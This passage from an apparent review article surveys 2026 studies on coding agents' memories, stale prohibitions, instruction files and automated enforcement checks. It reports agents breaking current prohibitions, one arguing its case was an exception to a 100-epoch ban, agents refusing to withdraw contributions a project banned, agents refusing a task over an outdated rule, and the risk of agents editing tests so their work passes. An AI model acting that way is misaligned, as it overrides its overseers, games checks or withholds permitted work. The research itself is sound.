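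Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran this test many times. In some runs the prohibition was still valid, but the agent couldn't know that when choosing what to check. Agents checked the discount memory in 20.1% of runs, compared with the 33% expected from picking two of the six memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition in that memory with a neutral statement, agents checked it in 66.9% of runs. The cause is not clear. Agents may check a prohibition less because it looks settled, and Nakayashiki's earlier work found that they mostly check memories that support their existing plan.

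When the newer record had withdrawn the ban, agents followed the outdated version 77.3% of the time. Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the discount memory and left the other to the agent. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The same redirection changed almost nothing when the ban was still valid.

Agents chose to check the ban itself in 32 of the 150 runs, and they followed the correction every time. In the other 118 runs, they made the right choice twice.

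The result held up in a second scenario, about choosing a supplier, where the number rose from 36 to 146 of 150 after Nakayashiki corrected a misleading deadline in the text. With ten further models, it rose from 92 to 247 of 250. The size of the effect varied widely because some models checked the ban on their own much more often than others.

It also depended on how scarce the checks were:

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Runs in which the agent checked the ban | Expected from random choice |
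|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

### A rule that redirected the checks

Redirecting a check by hand requires knowing which memory is stale. Nakayashiki therefore tried a one-sentence rule that doesn't require this knowledge, telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions. In a store with three such memories, one of them stale, the rule raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150 when agents had two checks. A rule of the same form that told agents to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

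When agents could make only one check, the rule raised the share of runs that checked the outdated prohibition from 0.3% to 43.7%. Picking one of the three prohibitions at random would give 33%, so the rule gets agents to check prohibitions but helps much less with finding the one that has changed.

In another experiment, showing agents the date of each memory's latest source record did not help, though three of the six memories had a source newer than the memory itself. Agents checked the stale ban 4 points less often, a difference small enough to be chance. The date shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters to the decision.

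The scenario was artificial, with six memories and a strict limit on checks. Nakayashiki wrote the text that made one of the memories stale, so the 77.3% doesn't measure how often real bans are out of date. The stale ban also always blocked the tempting action, which is the case where the rule works best. Nakayashiki counts this as a limitation, which it is for stored facts in general, but it matters less for prohibitions because a stale ban does most harm when it blocks the option an agent would otherwise choose. A coding agent could apply the rule by opening the source of any ban before letting it rule out the best-looking fix.

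### Changes that nobody announces

In Nakayashiki's archive, a checked source always came with its correction, but often no such notice exists. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a new fact has undermined an old one when nobody points it out. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop suggesting bike routes for a while.

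Their benchmark has 400 such cases inside conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and asks about each case in three ways. The same questions would apply to the timer if a colleague had mentioned that the login server now keeps old tokens valid for a minute:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds. ("Is a timer still unsafe here?")
- A misleading request takes the old belief for granted. ("Since we can't use a timer, write a message that explains the pause.")
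- An ordinary request mentions neither fact. ("Remove the pause.")

The best model scored 55.2% overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when a request contained one, and often failed to act on new information they could retrieve. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so current scores may be considerably higher. The ordinary request matters most for rejected approaches, because a developer who wants the pause gone will rarely mention the server's release notes.

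### When an old record is worse than none

An outdated memory can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with tasks in which the correct tool suddenly changed. After the change, agents with a memory that only added entries succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for agents with no memory. The TEPA method, which retires entries that new results contradict, reached 95%. Simple programs chose the actions in these tests, so the figures describe how the memories behave, not how a language model would respond to them.

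Zhou and colleagues also explain that a memory does more harm than good when the error rate from a stale entry exceeds the benefit of everything else in the memory. If a stale entry reaches the agent with probability ξ and the agent follows it with probability η, the entry causes errors at a rate of at least ξ·η. If both probabilities are 80%, that rate is at least 64%, which very few memories could make up for.

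TEPA gives every entry a key, such as "tool for CSV files", and counts later results under that key that support or contradict the entry. Once an entry has at least five results, one test retires it if (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3, where s is the number of supporting results and f the number of contradicting ones. This test would retire an entry with three supporting results only after nine contradicting ones. A second test uses only recent results and reacts faster.

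This works for advice to do something, but an agent that obeys a ban produces no results that could contradict it. Last-write-wins, a memory that saves only successful experiences, had a similar weakness in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It kept its old entry until something new succeeded, and it also scored 21%. Evidence that a ban is outdated therefore has to come from outside the agent's ordinary work, such as from a new policy or a deliberate retest.

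An outdated note does more harm when its date makes it look current. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models of different sizes a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that named Room A. The three larger models ignored the note when it looked old, but the largest, with 8 billion parameters, followed it in 94% to 100% of cases when the researchers made it look newer than the calendar entry. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry was enough to mislead the larger models, which could read the dates correctly and followed the newer source.

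All four models are far smaller than those behind today's coding agents, but a stronger model might also favour the newer of two dates, since doing so is sensible. Any system that redates a record when copying, merging or summarising it can make an old ban look new. A record should therefore have two dates, one for the decision and one for the last time somebody checked it. Labelling the notes helped the larger of the four models most, while removing the conflict before the model received either note brought all four close to a perfect score.

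### Outdated instruction files

A stale instruction has more weight in a context file than in an ordinary memory, because an agent receives the file as instructions. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects where the file specified one coding convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

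Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree and to report each conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and in all 160 runs they reported the conflicts they found.

The sentence is a good remedy for outdated descriptions, but it could lead agents to ignore prohibitions. In the project with 74 imports of a banned library, an agent that follows the existing code would import the library again. The sentence also would not help with the ban on 24-hour tokens, because code that obeys a ban looks the same whether or not the ban still applies. A safer wording would tell agents to follow the code only over statements that describe it, and would still ask them to report all conflicts.

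Reports matter because agents seldom repair the file. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated instructions from real projects in 732 runs. One was a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. Agents still fixed nearly every bug, but none corrected the instruction, so the next session would make the same extra calls.

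Correcting the wrong test command worked better than deleting it. With no test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about as many calls as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Chu similarly found that, for overgeneralised restrictions, stating what was actually permitted helped more than removing the false restriction.

These agents at least had a missing folder to alert them. In *Codified Context* (2026), an account of building a large program with agents, an outdated description of a game's combat rules led an agent to connect new code to a part the project had abandoned. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. An agent that obeys an outdated ban gets no such warning, because all its tests can pass.

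### Rules that newer models may not need

A rule can also exist because of the agent itself. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged every repeatable agent mistake for six weeks in a private repository of job applications, language notes and deadlines. Three agent tools worked in the repository daily under shared rules, and each mistake led to a fix.

The log reached 118 failures. Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48, although 35 of those came from a single day of audits. At least 39 failures came back in some form after a fix. The rules grew from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366 within 18 days. A manual clean-up removed a third of the text, but the remaining text had grown by 27% by the end of the study.

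Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures in copies of the repository, with and without the fix, using Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation | Automatic check before a commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
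| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check before a commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a git command | Program that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

This table supports only limited conclusions. Only the second row tests whether a model still needs a written rule, and it has just three runs per condition. Every run in the third row included a written ban on the dash, and no agent in the fourth row came close to running the dangerous command. Most of the original failures also involved other models, so the replay doesn't show that an upgrade fixed them.

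The last row shows how an old rule can wrongly block a task. The rule told agents to put off optional work when a deadline was close. The repository was a copy from an earlier date, but the computer's clock showed 19 October, so the agent treated old deadlines as urgent and refused the task.

A newer model may not need a rule even if the rule isn't stale. The warning about a reversed decision is still true, but p in the value formula, the chance of a mistake without the record, may have fallen close to zero. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and when to test it again. All 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so this kind of test is practical for failures that are easy to reproduce. It would not suit a ban from the security team, which applies however capable the model is.

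Asking a model to look for outdated text helps, but the model will miss some of it. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements on average, and three audits together found 64%. Nearly everything they reported was correct. Across nine audits by three models, agents found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that only git history could reveal. A model auditing the project's files would be even less likely to notice a change in a policy stored elsewhere.

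### Four remedies and what each one misses

| Remedy | Where it works well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Temporary measures and weakly supported records | Changes before the date, and bans that are still valid after it |
| Revision when new facts arrive | Changes that somebody writes into the store | Changes that nobody records, and links that nobody stored |
| Checking the source at the time of use | Facts that the code or an open document can confirm | Sources the agent can't reach or doesn't choose to check |
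| Tying the record to a version of the code | Reverted changes and separate branches | Changes outside the repository |

An expiry date is simple to apply because it requires no knowledge of what has changed, but it can also remove a ban that still applies. Suppose the security policy changes about once every two years and every ban expires after 90 days. The chance that the policy has changed by then is only about 12%, so in most cases the store would drop a valid ban. Using the date to prompt someone to review the ban avoids this, but the ban can still go out of date before the review. In Ghimire and Damian's study, half the path statements that went stale did so within about 20 days.

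Revision on writing changes old records as soon as a new fact arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for other memories that each new fact affects. Agents then read from a store that is already consistent, an arrangement that also worked best in Hu and Ramachandran's tests. But the new fact has to reach the store first. If the security team announces version 4 by email, no memory system will revise anything until somebody tells an agent. Revision can also wrongly mark current entries as out of date, as happened to thousands of entries in FR-Bank.

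Copilot's agents check a memory's citations when they use it. According to GitHub, an agent should save a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory, and save the memory again with a new date if it is confirmed and useful. GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or missing citations, and reports that agents caught them in every test case. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of pull requests from the agent with memory and 83% from the agent without it. The trial measured the effect of memory as a whole, and GitHub didn't compare it with a memory that skips the citation check.

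A memory of a prohibition may cite the wrong evidence. If a memory of the ban on 24-hour tokens cites only the renewal code, it still passes the check after the policy changes. The agent may then save it again with today's date, which makes the outdated ban look current. The memory has to cite the policy itself, and the agent needs permission to open that policy.

Storing records as files in the repository ties them to code versions, so each branch has its own set. If a team reverts the commit that introduced inline renewal, git also removes a decision record added in the same commit, while notes in a separate memory store would remain. Few memory systems can undo their own changes in this way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes rollback as the rarest capability.

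But if that record also describes the timer's failure, a revert removes that description too, even though the login server still cancels old tokens. A team also loses a record of a failure when it abandons the experimental branch where the record was committed. It can avoid both problems by committing these records to the main branch, separately from the code.

The remedies fit different records. The timer's failure depends on how the login server behaves, so the best check is to look at the server's current version and repeat the 20 exports if it has changed. The ban depends on a document, and could look like this:

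```
Don't issue tokens that last 24 hours.
Source: security policy, version 3, section 2
Decided: 10 January 2026, security team
Last checked: 2 November 2026
If this blocks the best fix: open the current policy first.
If the policy has changed: tell the user and propose a correction here.
```

The link and the last two lines apply Nakayashiki's finding by having the agent check the ban just when following it would have a drawback. The decision and the check have separate dates so that a recent check isn't mistaken for a recent decision. Under these instructions, an agent that finds version 4 reports the change instead of starting to issue 24-hour tokens on its own, and somebody then corrects the record for every later session.

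## Whether agents follow the prohibitions they read

An agent may break a prohibition that is correct, current and in its context window. The research agent that kept training its model for 100 epochs did so even though its instruction file forbade it. How often agents break prohibitions seems to depend mostly on how much they would have to give up to obey.

### Retrieved but not used

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. The agents handled short jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The user mentioned a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and changed it in a later one. In the final session, the agent had to use the latest value in a tool call. Agents without memory never succeeded, because the value appeared only in the earlier sessions.

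An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, with a memory based on similarity search, retrieved the latest value in 55 of the final sessions but used it in only 30. The search could return the old value beside the new one without showing which was newer, which probably explains many of the 25 misses. But agents that had the full transcripts in order also left facts unused, up to half the time when a task required several at once.

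The true rate of use is probably somewhat higher than 30 in 55, because the program that searched the agent's tool calls for the value missed some uses. A person who checked 100 sessions found seven in which this had happened. The values were also facts for the agent to use, rather than prohibitions. Compliance with a prohibition is harder to measure because it leaves no such value in the tool calls.

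### Banning a word

The simplest prohibition is an instruction not to use a certain word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why models break such instructions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model had to complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" with one word, first freely and then with the expected word forbidden.

Rana calls the word's pull "semantic pressure" and defines it as P₀, the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. Over 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation rose with P₀ roughly like this:

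violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

The formula gives a violation rate of 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. The measured rates were 5% for words with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for words with P₀ of 0.8 or above. The ban still had a large effect on the second group, because the model would have chosen those words at least 80% of the time without it.

Rana found some support for a popular explanation of such failures, that naming a word makes a model more likely to produce it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. More often, the ban lowered the probability by too little. For words the model was very likely to produce without the ban, the average reduction was 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it didn't. Part of that gap follows from how the study defined failure, since a model can only fail if the word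 remains likely.

The test is unusually hard. "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to the question about France, so the model cannot both obey the prohibition and answer correctly. It also had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models that can reason before they answer may do much better.

The word that Leth banned from the food journal is a close match, because it kept seeming like the natural choice. For such cases, Rana suggests filtering the output as well as instructing the model. For an app, the filter could be a search for the word in the interface text.

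### Banning a detour

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to conclude the opposite, that prohibitions are the most helpful rules a coding agent can have. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a file of 18 rules, removed one rule at a time, and counted how many of 35 bug-fixing tasks the agent still solved.

Removing three of the rules lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, and all three were prohibitions:

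- Without "do not refactor unrelated code", the agent solved seven fewer tasks.
- Without the ban on new dependencies, it solved three fewer.
- Without the ban on changing unrelated files, it solved two fewer.

Removing any of four other rules raised the success rate by more than five points, and all four were positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style". The remaining 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

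Only the first result was statistically significant on its own, and it would not be after correcting for the 18 comparisons. The split between positive and negative rules appears with a cut-off of five points but disappears with a cut-off of ten. The researchers also tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved without rules. The ban on new dependencies was among the worst, with four failures, although about two would be expected by chance. On the same 35 tasks, the agent did no better with all 18 rules than with none.

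A separate comparison on 58 tasks suggests that the rules' content mattered little. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or files picked at random from other projects. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for writing more prohibitions.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Rana counted how often the model broke the ban, while Zhang and colleagues counted how often the agent fixed the bug and did not check whether it had obeyed the rules. A helpful rule could therefore improve an agent's average results even if the agent broke it in some runs.

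The prohibitions also differ in what the agent has to give up, and a ban is harder to follow when it rules out the best available answer than when it rules out a distraction. An agent fixing a bug doesn't need to refactor unrelated code, so obeying the rule against it leaves the agent with less to do and fewer chances to break something. In Rana's test, the forbidden word was the answer itself.

Most records of rejected approaches are of the second kind. The background timer is worth recording because it looks like the best way to remove the pause, and this also makes the ban on it hard to follow. An agent has advantages over the model in Rana's test, since it can reason before acting and usually has other ways to finish the task. So 44% is not an estimate of how often an agent would build the timer, but the effect is probably in the same direction for agents.

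### When obeying means stopping

Some prohibitions leave an agent no way to finish its task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules for contributions made with AI. The agents had to prepare a fix and a pull request description. Each issue tested one of four rules: decline to contribute because the project bans AI contributions, disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human.

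Agents rarely looked for the rules. When the policy was in a file that didn't load automatically, they opened it in 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then put the rule's exact text in AGENTS.md. In a separate test, when agents had broken a rule, the researchers told them which one and asked them to correct the work.

| Rule | Complied without help | Complied with the rule in AGENTS.md | Corrected after feedback |
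|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to contribute | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Too few cases | 0% to 33% |

The ranges cover the four agents. GPT-5.5 was the only agent that declined after reading the ban in AGENTS.md, and it did so in three of 30 runs. When the researchers pointed out the violation and asked it to withdraw its work, it refused in all 30 cases. The figures for leaving a step to a human come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

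Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add to their work but resist those that undo it. That fits the table, but another explanation is possible. The user had asked for a fix, and the ban came from a file in the project, so an agent may have put the user's request first. The agents also prepared the contribution but did not send it, and an agent could reasonably let the user decide whether to submit it. The study counted such runs as violations, since it required the agent to state that it was declining because of the policy.

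A ban on one approach is usually much easier to obey than a ban on contributing. But if the team has ruled out the timer and the 24-hour token, and nobody will change the login server, there may be no permitted way to remove the pause. In that case the agent should explain this and stop, but these results suggest it may well build something forbidden instead.

GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 8% of runs when the rule was in AGENTS.md, but it ran them in all 27 cases where it got feedback after skipping them. A reminder about a specific omission can work even when the same instruction at the start of the session doesn't.

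### Written rules and contrary code

Agents follow written rules much more reliably when the rules leave them a good way to finish the work. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a feature that could be designed equally well in two ways to a small web application. For example, the program could return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted both.

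Without any existing examples, the agents nearly always chose the same design. If all the existing code did it the other way, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then wanted the new feature to differ from the existing code, and tried several ways of asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol for this:

| Guidance | Trials with the requested design and working code |
|---|---|
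| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| A rule and an example | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the design and stated that it took precedence over the existing code. In a separate test, the rule worked in all 60 trials, whether it was in the task description or the agent's instruction file. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 of 120.

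These were positive rules, and the agent could follow them without failing the tests, which accepted either design. The results therefore show the best case for compliance, not a typical rate for prohibitions. A team with old code that breaks a new ban can still use the same wording. In the project with 74 remaining imports of a banned library, for example, the rule could state that it takes precedence over those imports. Without a written rule, an agent that sees inline renewal in the code has an example of what the team chose, but no instruction to keep it when asked for a change.

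### Longer files and longer sessions

People often advise keeping context files short and putting important rules at the top. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One line in the context file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. No agent added the comment without that instruction.

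Agents added the required comment to 60% to 68% of functions when the file containing the instruction was 25 to 500 lines long, and the differences could easily be chance. Moving the instruction within the file, adding more context files or contradicting the instruction in a second file had no detectable effect either. The type of task mattered more. Agents added the comment to 71% of functions when they built a new dashboard, but only 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar.

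Compliance also fell during a session. The odds that the agent would add the comment were about 5.6% lower with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that complies 70% of the time would be down to about 57% ten functions later. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall fall. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. Because the instruction was a requirement, the pattern suggests that prohibitions aren't the only rules agents follow less as a long session goes on.

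Following rules also adds to the cost of a task, beyond the cost of reading them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones. The files raised the cost per task by more than 20% on average. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

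The agents generally followed the files. For example, they used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Much of the extra cost came from following the files, because the agents ran more tests and read more files. In the formula for a record's value, r should therefore include any extra work that the record causes.

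A success rate based on tests can't measure the main benefit of a prohibition, because code that uses a prohibited 24-hour token would still pass the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting human-written context files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the project, and many prohibitions fit that description.

### Alternatives and reasons

If agents resist a ban because it blocks the obvious way to finish, it makes sense to offer them another way. *AgentGuard* (2026) turns observed failures into rules with five parts, one of which is the smallest change that avoids the problem while still achieving the goal. In that format, the timer's failure could become:

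```
When: workers share a login token
Do not: renew the token on a timer
Unless: a lock holds back other requests during the renewal
Instead: renew the token after a request fails
Apply at: before editing the renewal code
```

The "Unless" line also keeps agents from overgeneralising the rule. Here the alternative, inline renewal, only partly helps because it causes the pause the developer wants to remove. The lock is more useful to an agent trying to remove that pause.

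Giving a reason might make agents more likely to comply, but none of the studies described here tested the same prohibition with and without a reason. McMillan's instruction always came with a reason, which was that an internal audit system required it. The rule in Zhu and colleagues' experiment included its priority but no reason.

Recording the reason for a prohibition could make agents either more or less likely to follow it. A reason helps an agent recognise related mistakes, such as renewing on page loads, but it also lets the agent argue that the prohibition doesn't apply. In the 100-epoch case, the instruction file gave a reason, and the agent claimed that its situation was different. When an agent's situation really is different, a good record should let it discover that. Reasons could therefore reduce obedience and still improve decisions, by leading to more justified exceptions.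 Until somebody tests this, the better argument for recording reasons is that people and agents need them to judge when a prohibition applies.

### Turning a prohibition into a test

A program can enforce some prohibitions even if the agent ignores them, by checking each change and rejecting any that breaks a rule. A test can examine the new change this way, as can a lint rule, which searches code for forbidden patterns. PROJECTMEM's check before an edit instead reports what previously failed in that file.

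The limit on login tokens is easy to test if the application sets their lifetime:

```
// Security policy, version 3, section 2
test("login tokens last at most one hour", () => {
  expect(config.tokenLifetimeSeconds).toBeLessThanOrEqual(3600);
});
```

This catches a 12-hour token as well as a 24-hour one, and works even if the agent has never read the policy.

The timer is harder to check for. A lint rule that flags any timer in the renewal code would also flag a safe one with a lock, and it would miss code that renews a token whenever a user opens a page. A behavioural test avoids both mistakes. It can use a fake login server that cancels the old token as soon as it issues a new one. The test holds back one request, triggers whatever would make the application renew early, then releases the request and checks that it succeeds.

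The test controls the order of events, so it can produce the unlucky case every time, and the developer no longer needs 29 successful exports to be fairly confident that a fix works. The test also suits the record of a failed attempt better than a ban on one technique does, because it leaves agents free to try any design that avoids the race.

### ContextCov

Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, describes a system that generates such checks from an agent's instruction file. It works in several steps:

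1. A program splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to backend tests.
2. A model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own.
3. A model sorts the rules by what they govern: commands, code patterns, the structure of the project, or design principles that require judgement.
4. For the first three kinds, a coding agent writes a small program that checks the rule. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model that will review the code.

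To enforce rules about commands, the system puts its own version of a tool such as `npm` where the agent's shell will find it first. This version checks the command, then blocks it or passes it to the real tool. Checks for code patterns parse the source code, and checks for project structure examine which parts of the program import which others. Reviews of design principles only produce warnings.

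In an example based on the VS Code project, the file forbids `npm run compile`. An agent that tries to run it gets an error message with the rule and a pointer to the build output to check instead. Similarly specific, well-timed feedback worked for verification in Yang and colleagues' study.

Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings.

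| Method | Final changes with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instruction file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

Agents in the last two rows had up to five rounds of feedback. The checks didn't hinder bug fixing and may have helped, but sessions took longer, averaging 422 seconds with ContextCov compared with 328 with the file alone.

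The compliance figures favour ContextCov because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the results. An agent could reach 100% by satisfying a check that misread the rule. When people reviewed 384 places the checks had flagged in existing code, they agreed with 82.8% of the flags, so roughly one in six was wrong. The sample included only flagged code, so it doesn't show how many violations the checks missed. The comparison is good evidence that agents respond to precise error messages, but weaker evidence that 88.3% of the changes followed the rules as their authors meant them.

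ContextCov also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it takes "use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma accepts such false alarms because developers can correct the rule or add an exception. That is reasonable for a choice of package manager, but a strict reading of a record of a failed attempt is likely to overgeneralise, so a person should review the check before it can block anything.

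### Models that look for broken decisions

When no simple program can check a decision, a model can compare it with the code. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tried this with 980 architecture decision records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a search found the five most similar pieces of code. A small model then judged whether the code followed the decision, violated it, or was not enough to tell, and three other models reviewed its answer.

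Experts checked 305 of the results. The best model was right 91% of the time and the weakest 83%. The best model found 88% of the violations in the sample, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. These models had only 8 to 15 billion parameters, so today's leading models would probably do better.

The models had the most trouble recognising when the code couldn't answer the question. Even the best model gave a verdict in nearly a third of those cases. Of the 92 decisions that at least one model misjudged, the largest group (42%) concerned infrastructure and deployment, where much of the evidence is in settings or services outside the code.

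The method also needs changes before it can detect rejected approaches. Su and colleagues left out decisions marked as rejected or superseded, and they told the models to report a violation if the code contained no trace of the decision. That instruction works for a decision to use a certain database, but it would report code that obeys a ban on timers, because that code contains no timer. For a rejected option, the model should check whether it appears in the new change. A search limited to five pieces of code could easily miss it, so the model should receive the whole change.

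### What a check can't enforce

Many rejections have reasons that no program can test. If a team rejects a change because it would take two weeks, or because one customer complained about something similar, the code contains nothing to measure. A program could still forbid the option, but it couldn't detect when the reason stopped applying. Records of these rejections have to remain as text that an agent reads and weighs.

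A test may miss some violations of the rule it enforces. For example, if the login server's settings control how long tokens last, a test in the application won't detect a change to those settings. An agent may also edit a test to make its work pass, so a team should require a person's approval for changes to the tests that enforce prohibitions.

Like a written ban, a check can remain after the reason for it is gone, and it then does more damage because it works every time. In the earlier example, where a server change had made timers safe, the stale written record wasted almost 0.8 minutes per session. A stale lint rule against timers would waste more, 1.2 minutes, because agents didn't always see or follow the written record. The test with the fake login server would have the same problem as the lint rule, because the fake server would keep cancelling old tokens after the real one had stopped.

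On the other hand, a failed check is visible, while nobody may notice an agent quietly obeying an outdated ban. The error message should therefore include the source of the rule and the person who can change it:

```
Blocked: login tokens may last at most one hour.
Source: security policy, version 3, section 2
Owner: security team
If the policy has changed, ask the owner to update this test.
```

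This message should go to a person as well as the agent, because a team can't count on its agents to pass the question on. In Yang and colleagues' study, no agent in 37 runs left a reserved step to a human without being prompted.

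## How to test whether remembered constraints are respected

If no agent has built a background timer since the team recorded its rejection, the record may be working. But there may have been no session that involved token renewal, or agents might have avoided the timer anyway. To find out, the team has to give the same task to agents with and without the record and compare what they build.

### What existing benchmarks measure

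Most tests of memory check whether a system can find a fact. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how the developers of 52 memory systems had evaluated them. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which both consist of questions about long conversations, accounted for 62% of benchmark uses. None of the developers also reported results on tasks that an agent carries out, but the survey excluded systems tested only on such tasks.

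The researchers also rated the seven benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they used against eight demands. Only two of the seven make the demand that the agent learn from or avoid failed attempts held in memory: ALFWorld, the household simulation, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks. None of the seven was built to test whether a memory drops information the agent should no longer use.

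Even those two don't measure how often an agent repeats a failure. On ALFWorld, every memory starts with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts from other runs, and the score is the share of tasks the agent completes. With the model Qwen3-32B, the best memory raised the score from 22.4% to 32.1%, but the successful attempts alone might explain that gain.

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle objects in simulated surroundings, has a measure much closer to what is needed. Its Error Recurrence Rate counts runs in which an agent repeats a mistake that its earlier experience should have prevented, such as opening a container it already knows is unusable. A program computes the rate from the agent's actions. Failing the task doesn't count as a recurrence, but repeating the mistake does, even if the agent recovers and finishes the task.

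### PAST-Bench

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) tests how agents use stored experience on 204 tasks in 26 scenarios. Each scenario is a series of fresh sessions. An early session might contain a preference, a procedure or a correction, and a later one requires the agent to use it without a reminder. The agent does each later task twice, once with access to what was stored in earlier sessions and once without. The instructions, tools and scoring are the same both times, so the difference in scores estimates the value of the stored experience.

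Stored experience raised the scores of all seven models with an agent framework called Hermes, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept the model the same but switched the framework to Agent-Zero, stored experience lowered the score by 0.08. These differences vary from run to run. Over three runs with one model, the gain was 0.13 ± 0.04 with Hermes and 0.15 ± 0.06 with an improved version, which is too close to show that the improvement worked overall.

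PAST-Bench also checks for evidence that an agent got its result by saving and using the right information. Hermes scored 0.64 on this measure and another framework, nanobot, scored 0.57, although both gained 0.13. Other sessions give agents outdated or irrelevant memories to rule out other explanations for a gain.

Seven of the scenarios replace an old rule or fact with a new one, then test whether the agent uses the new one instead of the old one. GPT-5.4's average score on these rose from 0.46 without stored experience to 0.80 with it. This is good evidence that agents can act on a recorded change. But the scenarios are synthetic, and the overall score does not distinguish between repeating a rejected approach and avoiding a good one because of an outdated rejection.

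### A rejected module in NP-Bench

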